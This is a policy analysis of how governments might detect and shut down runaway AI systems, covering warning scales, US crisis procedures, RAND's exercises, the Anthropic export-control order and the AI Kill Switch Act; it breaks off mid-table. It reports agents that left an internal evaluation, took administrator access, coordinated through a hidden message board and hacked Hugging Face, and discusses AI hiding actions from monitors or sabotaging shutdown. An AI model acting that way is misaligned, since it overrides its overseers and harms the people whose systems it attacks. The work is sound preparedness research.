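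Governments could see more than independent researchers if they had access to cloud companies' records. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or self-copying as low from open sources but high with regulatory access. They recommend formal arrangements for sharing such data, because the companies that hold it generally aren't looking for runaway AI systems. In a fast and hidden event, sharing this data would probably help more than having additional analysts search public websites.

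### A scale for warnings

Officials need a way to judge when scattered signals add up to a serious danger. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) presents the Institute for Security and Technology's five-level scale for this purpose, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. The scale relies on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The table gives the main criteria.

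| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
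| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrective measures do not work, and harm occurs at scale |

The higher levels mostly describe incidents that have already happened several times or caused harm. This suits a danger that builds up slowly, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider most likely, but it is less useful for a sudden first event. A partial exception is that a single system showing several indicators at once can reach level three or four. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what level the world is at now, but they warn that by level four the systems may already be in wide use.

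In the July case, if officials had applied the scale to OpenAI's agents alone, it would have shown a low risk for nearly all the time in which a warning could have prevented the attack. Every sign from those agents in May and June came from training or tests, which suggests level one. Within days of the break-in, the same agents would have qualified for level three and arguably level four.

Treating internal deployment as real use would correct much of this, because agents inside a company can have real access to the internet and sensitive systems. The unauthorised internet access in May would then have counted as an isolated incident, at level two. By 5 July, responders had found agents that had taken administrator access and were coordinating through a hidden message board. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count coordination between AI systems that circumvents human control as manipulation.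 The agents would therefore arguably have shown two indicators and reached level three six days before they entered Hugging Face.

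## Deciding what to do before the cause is known

Officials often have to respond to a cyberattack before anyone knows who or what is behind it. A foreign government, a criminal group and an AI system acting on its own could all leave similar traces. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been disabling power stations, the government would have had to choose a response days before anyone knew whose agents they were.

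### From agency staff to the President

In the United States, a decision that serious would normally go through the National Security Council, which advises the President and coordinates the departments. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a White House memorandum from President Trump, sets out its procedures. At the lowest level, policy coordination committees of officials from different departments, usually assistant secretaries, work out the options. The Deputies Committee, made up mostly of the departments' second-ranking officials, checks that the analysis is ready for a decision. The cabinet-level Principals Committee then recommends a course to the President, who chairs the full council.

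The Principals Committee can settle a matter only if every voting member present agrees or abstains. A single member who thinks the President should decide can send it to the full council. This keeps the President from learning too late of a serious objection, but it can add another meeting in an emergency.

Trump's memorandum sets no time limit for handling a crisis. Its fixed deadlines concern meeting minutes, which an official has three business days to dispute. Under President Obama, the White House (2009) made the Deputies Committee responsible for day-to-day crisis management and let any principal or deputy ask it to meet in that role. Trump's memorandum does not include that provision.

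In practice, officials can skip levels. The National Security Advisor can call the principals together directly, and a cabinet secretary who already has the legal power can act without the President. In June 2026, about a day after receiving a tip, the government issued an order that took Anthropic's models offline, though in that case officials knew which company to order. The formal sequence is therefore a poor guide to how fast a decision could be, but it does show how many people could delay one if they disagreed about the cause.

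The council could also meet without the Secretary of Commerce, who would receive developers' incident reports under the proposed federal law but is not on the memorandum's list of council members. The National Security Advisor can invite any senior official, but would have to realise early on that the problem involved an AI developer.

### Who would coordinate a cyber emergency

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (White House, 2016) created separate arrangements for cyberattacks. Agencies handle most incidents through ordinary procedures, but a "significant" one calls for special coordination. A standing Cyber Response Group then weighs the options and advises the Deputies Committee. A temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings together the agencies and, where appropriate, the companies involved. Either senior committee, the Cyber Response Group, or two or more agencies acting together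 can order its creation without waiting for the President.

Trump's memorandum overrides earlier directives on the council where they conflict, but it does not mention these cyber groups, so it is uncertain how closely officials would follow the 2016 procedure in late 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, has drafted an update to the plan that accompanies the directive, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025). According to SecurityWeek, the draft has a detection phase, in which officials work out whether an incident is significant, followed by a response phase. A runaway agent that broke into a hundred small companies might look like a hundred ordinary hacks, none of which would justify special coordination on its own.

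The people in charge have also been changing. In November 2026, Trump replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, while CISA still lacked a permanent head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Days later, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was named to run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed a successor (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). CISA had lost 30% of its workforce by March, according to a 2026 commentary by the law firm Kennedys, *Will the executive branch's new cyber strategy be a watershed moment*.

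Clayton also chairs the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers covering "model control and accountability".

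Having one person responsible for intelligence, AI policy and cybersecurity could speed up a response, because the same person would receive both a warning about an AI system and a report of a hack. It could also create a bottleneck, and Clayton, as intelligence director, has no vote on the Principals Committee. Experts interviewed for Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) worry that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators because it excludes CISA. In an emergency, those operators would have to disconnect the systems under attack.

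### How long attribution has taken

The clearest public evidence on timing comes from earlier cyberattacks. The table shows the time between an attack beginning or becoming public and the US government publicly naming a culprit.

| Attack | Start of count | Public attribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry, a worm that locked users' files | 12 May 2017 | North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 221 days |
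| SolarWinds, a compromise of widely used software | 13 December 2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service, 15 April 2021 | 123 days |
| Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal group, 10 May 2021 | 3 days |

Governments sometimes know who was responsible well before they say so publicly, because naming another country has diplomatic consequences. The analysis therefore probably took less time than the longer intervals suggest. Attribution was quick in the Colonial Pipeline case partly because ransomware gangs usually want their victims to know whom to pay. A runaway agent would have no such reason to identify itself. In July 2026, attribution came nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and it came from the two companies.

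The SolarWinds response shows that a government can act before naming a culprit. On 13 December 2020, the day the compromise became public, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software. Three days later, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. They did not say that the hackers were probably Russian until 5 January, 23 days after the order. The order came quickly once someone had noticed the problem, but the hackers had been distributing corrupted updates since the spring.

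These dates do not show how long the decisions took. The council's deliberations are usually secret, and there appears to be no public record of how long a cyber emergency took to go from the first alert through the agency, the deputies and the principals to the President. Any estimate of how long this would take in a loss-of-control event is therefore a guess.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

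The most detailed public account of how officials might make such a decision comes from RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the participants on the crisis, and they had to recommend a response to the President.

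The current officials came from the departments of defence, state, treasury and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. But analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of current or former officials.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
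|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that run water and power systems. Similar attacks are happening around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, and participants have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

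The game's second turn is set a week later. Officials have now confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. Participants reconsider their first decisions and choose what to do next.

### Why the culprit mattered

In all four runs, participants tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the best response to one suspect could be disastrous if another was responsible. China's role changed the most.

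| Suspected cause | Response that participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Runaway AI | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading | Vital partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it to help secure the world's networks. If officials wrongly blamed China for a runaway AI, they would alienate a country whose help they needed, and the AI could keep spreading. If they wrongly blamed AI for a Chinese attack, they might share sensitive information with the attacker. Waiting for better evidence avoids both mistakes but uses up the time available to respond.

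Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made participants favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. In a real crisis, slow attribution could therefore lead to a hasty decision as easily as a late one.

Even after learning that AI agents were responsible, participants wanted to know where the agents had come from, who owned them, and whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. They also wanted some idea of the agents' aims, so they could judge whether communication was possible.

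Participants asked for a way to analyse AI models and AI-driven attacks quickly. They noted that most of the necessary experts work for private companies and that officials would need information from the owners of the affected networks. A government could hire its own experts or agree in advance to borrow them from AI developers. Borrowing would be faster to arrange, but the analysts might come from the developer whose system was under suspicion.

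### Actions that do not depend on the cause

Participants thought some measures were sensible no matter who was responsible, and called them "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In principle, an action *a* is no-regret if it does at least as well as waiting under every possible cause *c*:

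V(a, c) ≥ V(wait, c) for every c

Here V is the value of the outcome. Strengthening defences comes close to meeting this test, because it helps against almost any attacker and does little harm if nobody attacks. Isolating a data centre is harder to justify, because cutting off an uncompromised one could needlessly interrupt hospitals or banks. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely it is that the data centre has been compromised. Officials may be able to establish that long before they know who compromised it. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion on the same basis.

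Such actions let a response begin while attribution continues. Suppose that detection and reporting take 10 hours, attribution takes a week, and deciding, issuing an order and carrying it out take 12 hours. The first measures would be in place after 190 hours if officials wait for attribution, but after 22 hours if they choose an action that does not depend on it. These early measures might only slow a runaway system, but that would give investigators more time to identify it.

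Governments can also do some of this work before a crisis. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal bodies 30 days to prioritise the cybersecurity of national security and military systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order also called for new security directives to civilian agencies and more help for states, local authorities and infrastructure operators. Better defences would also help against human hackers, so the money would be well spent even if a loss-of-control event never happened.

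### Shutdowns without a plan

Participants in every run wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect threatened infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do it. They questioned whether a wide shutdown was feasible and did not know which systems to switch off for a more selective one. When deciding what infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

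A targeted shutdown would require an inventory of robots, vehicles and control systems in use, and contacts at the companies that make and operate them. Many robots come from abroad, so some of those companies would be outside the United States. Some participants suggested building a physical off switch into each machine, because an attacker that controlled the software could disable a remote switch. Participants in two runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights, since a switch that lets the government turn off many people's devices could be abused or hacked.

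Participants also wanted to know what their emergency measures would do to the economy and the public. Disconnecting a power network might protect it from the agents but cause some of the harm the agents would have caused. In the two runs where participants discussed public messaging, they disagreed about whether officials should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others warned that people might destroy equipment needed for recovery.

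Once participants knew the attackers were AI agents, those in all four runs wanted to strike back. Their options ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they did not know which would work. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so even a good decision might not reach the people who had to carry it out. All the groups wanted a way to talk to China about a runaway AI, preferably one that both countries had set up in advance.

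Participants most lacked a plan for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. They wanted one, and indicated that the United States had neither thought this through nor built the means to do it. A year earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had recommended formal plans for particular AI emergencies, with agreed "triggers" for activating them. It also called for clearer responsibilities among agencies and a dedicated unit that would alert national security advisers. If officials had agreed beforehand which evidence justified isolating a data centre, they could spend the first hours checking that evidence instead of debating what would justify isolation.

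### What the exercises can show

An exercise like this is good at showing what decision-makers would ask for. Four groups independently wanted faster attribution and doubted that they could carry out a shutdown, which suggests a real weakness, especially since some participants had held senior posts. The finding that the responses conflict is also persuasive because the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on who took part.

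The exercises provide much less evidence about how quickly the government could respond. The week between the two turns was part of the scenario, so it isn't evidence that the government could attribute such an attack in a week. Participants were already assembled when the exercise began, and they received prepared options. In a real emergency, the lower committees and agency staff would first have to recognise the problem, reach the right people and draft those options, and the exercises left out most of that bureaucracy.

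The design may also have encouraged some of the findings. RAND set out to learn what capabilities and plans participants wanted, but participants did not have to say what they would give up in return. Its analysts identified the main themes from written notes and made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether quick attribution helps by giving it to future participants. Until someone tries this, the case for faster attribution rests on participants' judgement that it would improve their decisions. The scenario also began with deaths and obvious disruption, so it did not test whether officials would act on weaker signs.

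Officials took part in RAND's exercises, but these were not government drills. If governments held comparable exercises on AI emergencies in 2025 or 2026, they do not appear to have published the results. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies have been preparing for the aftermath of a disaster, but their plans are not evidence of how quickly a government would decide.

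Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government drills to check that the emergency response would work in a real crisis. To measure how long the decision takes, a drill would have to begin with an ambiguous report to the duty officer, perhaps at night, and leave staff to gather the evidence and reach the senior decision-makers on their own. Publishing only the time each step took would give outsiders their first real measurement of the decision time while revealing little about the country's weaknesses.

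## Legal powers and how quickly they can be used

Officials need legal authority to order an AI system shut down. The fastest known order took effect about a day after a tip. In that order, on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide that evening. Officials were worried about people misusing the models, and Congress has not yet passed a law for shutting down an AI system that acts on its own.

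### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the news reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

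On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the demand and four and a half hours after the letter.

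The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, but kept the option of reimposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

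The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when he refused. Senior officials called the controls a last resort, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us*.

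The government also disputes the role of the tip. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not say when officials did that evaluation. If they did it before Jassy called, the government took longer than a day to act.

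### Why the order came quickly

Other evidence suggests that officials had a head start. The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with suspected links to China had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Officials had therefore already chosen a legal tool and a company to use it on, whereas in a loss-of-control event they might still have to choose both.

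The tool was also unusually fast. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The departments of state, defence and energy, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve these letters. Kessler confirmed that no such review took place.

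The circumstances also helped. Amazon had access to the model, so a well-connected executive could describe the problem by phone. Everyone knew which company ran the model, and its leaders answered their phones and obeyed an order they thought mistaken. If a model had been misbehaving inside a developer that had not noticed, officials would have received no warning and would not have known which company to contact.

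The rule would also have done little against a system acting on its own. It controlled who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. The models went offline only because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones. A developer with a runaway agent on its own servers could have complied by limiting access to American staff while the agent kept running.

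The order therefore shows that the US government can restrict a known product within a day when the developer complies, but not that it could find a runaway system or had a procedure ready for one. On 3 August, five senators were still asking the administration what standards and legal authorities it would use to restrict a model, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

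Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order covered foreign nationals of every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

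A more basic difficulty is that no one may have exported anything. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. A release normally reveals the technology itself, such as its source code, but someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. As Mayer Brown points out, Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

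Commerce could reply that giving a foreign company access to a model amounts to releasing it, because the company might use the model's answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

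Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. After the letter became public, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". No court has settled the question. The Next Web reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

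The government's legal authority was doubtful, but this did not slow it in June because Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it. A company that had more to lose from a shutdown, or feared the penalties less, might keep its system running while officials spent time defending the order.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, suspend particular accounts or cut off all users. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would have a dedicated power to order them to use it.

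The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company operates the system, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue condition could exclude the models that officials worry about most. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have covered Anthropic's operation of Fable until 2027 at the earliest. A court might instead count revenue from the whole Claude family, and the Secretary could adjust the definitions by regulation, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

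The definition of a covered incident is much broader. Any one of these would qualify, provided that it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
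- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights without permission.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that such an incident "has occurred". A credible risk of one is not enough. Three of the four categories require no harm, so officials would not always have to wait for a disaster. An agent caught hiding its actions from a monitor would qualify, possibly days before it damaged anything. Officials would still need evidence of what the agent had done, and in most cases only the developer would have it.

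The "has occurred" test would probably have ruled out the June order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill deals with the problems of both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases. But a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in a test and that had caused no known harm does not fit any of the four categories well.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The bill sets no time limit for this. Its deadlines mostly cover steps before or after the decision.

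| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Secretary consults and decides | None |
| Company carries out the order | None; it must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has done so |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
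| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

An order remains in force while the Secretary reconsiders it, so a company could not delay a shutdown by appealing to the department. The bill does not specify whether the appeals court could suspend an order. Courts can normally do so, and a company that expected to win would ask for a suspension.

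A company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the fine would work as a threat. To force compliance, the department would have to ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge would then have to rule while the system was still running.

An order could require less than a full shutdown, because the action must be proportionate to the incident. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues for similar gradations. It would let the company fix its safeguards first and have regulators check the result, and would reserve a global shutdown for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Trying a repair first makes sense for a flaw like the one in Fable, because many people relied on the model. British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals had been using it. But in a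 fast loss-of-control event, waiting to see whether a repair worked could use up the time available, so officials would need to be able to start with the strongest measure.

### Testing the bill on the July intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face gave the bill much of its publicity, but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill excludes structured testing and applies to companies that offer the technology to third parties, whereas the intrusion began in an internal evaluation and relied mostly on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) compares both conditions with the facts of the breach. The mismatch may be due to timing, since the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

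A government lawyer could still argue that the bill covers the agents' attack on a real company. The bill exempts red-teaming but defines it as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. On that reading, the exemption protected only what they did inside the test. However, the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, which weakens the argument.

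The unreleased model might be covered too. The condition about third parties is part of the definition of a covered company, while covered technology is defined only by the cost of training. If OpenAI qualified because of its commercial models, an order might reach any sufficiently expensive model it ran. The lawyer could also point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI intended to sell, played a part.

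The sponsors' public statements support this broader reading, but not consistently. In August, Lieu justified the bill by referring to "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but his office's original announcement refers to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". A court would start from the bill's text, which makes coverage doubtful. Congress could fix this by explicitly covering internal deployment and ending the testing exemption as soon as a system acts outside its test environment.

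Even if it had clearly applied, the bill would have had little effect in July. An order must go to a particular company, and nobody connected the agents to OpenAI until 20 July, the day after OpenAI began stopping them. The bill's reporting deadline is as long as California's, so OpenAI's report could have arrived after the company had shut down the last related model. Even a report on the administrator access discovered on 5 July would not have been due until 20 July.

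At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, and his party takes control of the House in January, so he would be well placed to reintroduce the bill if it lapses. The rules requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability would be due 90 days after the bill became law. The Secretary's emergency power does not appear to depend on those rules, so it could probably be used sooner.

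### Other emergency powers in the United States

Several existing powers might help in an emergency, but Congress wrote them for other purposes.

| Power | What officials must find | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | An unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence users | Commerce Department | Controls foreign access, not the running of a model |
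| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | President | Exempts "informational materials" |
| Defense Production Act | That action is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence | President | Designed to direct production and supply |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a military system | Secretary of War | Restricts military purchasing |
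| CISA emergency directive | A substantial threat to a federal agency's information security | Secretary of Homeland Security | Binds only civilian federal agencies |

The Defense Production Act has the most flexible standard. It allows the President to make companies accept contracts and to control how goods and services are distributed. The government used it to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The Institute for Law & AI describes these broader powers as largely untested. The government could perhaps argue that computing power is a resource it may allocate, and so take it away from a runaway system, but it would be making that argument for the first time during an emergency. In February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply its models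 without restrictions on their use.

The emergency economic powers are better suited to a foreign attacker than to an American company's malfunctioning model, because they cover dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the exemption for informational materials could protect a model's outputs. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this route is even shakier than export controls.

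Several of these powers require officials to know something about the cause. The export-control and economic powers apply only if there is a foreign connection, and the Kill Switch bill applies only if an AI system has acted against its developer's intentions. If officials are slow to identify the cause, they could therefore be unsure both what to do and which law allows it. They could use a power sooner if it depended on what a system was doing, such as breaking into power companies, rather than on who or what was behind it.

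Officials can also ask a developer to stop its agents voluntarily. A developer that discovers its agents are out of control has strong reasons to stop them, as OpenAI did in July without an order. Legal power matters most when the company disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June, or when stopping would cost it a great deal.

### How quickly a court could intervene

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Department of War shows how long American courts can take when the government cites national security. On 27 February 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them and Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a judge in California blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after they began. She put her order on hold for a week to let the government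 appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential in a related case. In April, it refused to pause a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to the company and was reluctant to manage military procurement during a conflict. The court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The same court would review orders under the Kill Switch bill.

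These cases concerned government purchasing, so they are only a rough guide to how judges would treat a shutdown order. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the need is obvious. But a court that would not pause a purchasing ban is unlikely to allow a model to restart before seeing some evidence, if the government says the model is out of control. Courts therefore seem unlikely to delay the response much.

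The Constitution normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away an important right, but officials can act first in a genuine emergency. The government lost to Anthropic in California partly because it could not show that there was an emergency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. The memo also relied on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could alter or disable models already running on military systems, which the company could have corrected if anyone had asked.

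Officials who order a shutdown within hours will have little evidence and may misunderstand the technology. They could make the order easier to defend by recording at the time what they knew and why they could not wait, and by hearing the company's objections as soon as the system has stopped. It would also be easier to defend an order that expired after a few days unless officials renewed it with better evidence.

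Free-speech law adds some uncertainty because American courts have treated published computer code as a form of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the Constitution significantly constrains how the government can regulate advanced AI. The paper covers licensing of models and classification of research, which are permanent controls. A temporary order should be less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge if it targets what a system is doing rather than what the system or its developer has said. The California judge ruled against the government on free-speech grounds because she found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

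### Powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission already has a power that the American bill would create. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, The Next Web reports. Article 93 of the AI Act requires only that such a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission would not have to prove that harm had occurred. If a company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but the measure would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

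Nobody outside the Commission knows how quickly it could use its power under Article 93. The article sets no deadline or emergency procedure, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules, has published nothing to show whether the Commission has used the power. Because the power applies to products, the Commission can take a model off the European market but probably cannot recall one that was never on it, such as OpenAI's research model. A runaway system on an American developer's servers could keep running after every European customer had lost access.

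In the United Kingdom, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations that can override most other laws. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The emergency need only be "about to occur", so ministers could act earlier than the American bill allows. They must also believe that it threatens serious damage, for example to power or communications, and that existing laws are inadequate or too slow. An escaped agent that had not yet disrupted anything might therefore not qualify. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and courts can strike them down. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so there is no record of how long it would take to make the first regulations.

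## Whether a shutdown would still work

A lawful shutdown order, even one issued in time, stops an AI system only if someone can reach every computer the system depends on. This is fairly easy while the system runs on its developer's machines, but may be impossible once its weights are public. The table compares four situations, and a single event could pass through several of them.

| Where the system is | What has to stop | Who can act | How many must cooperate |
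|---|---|---|---|
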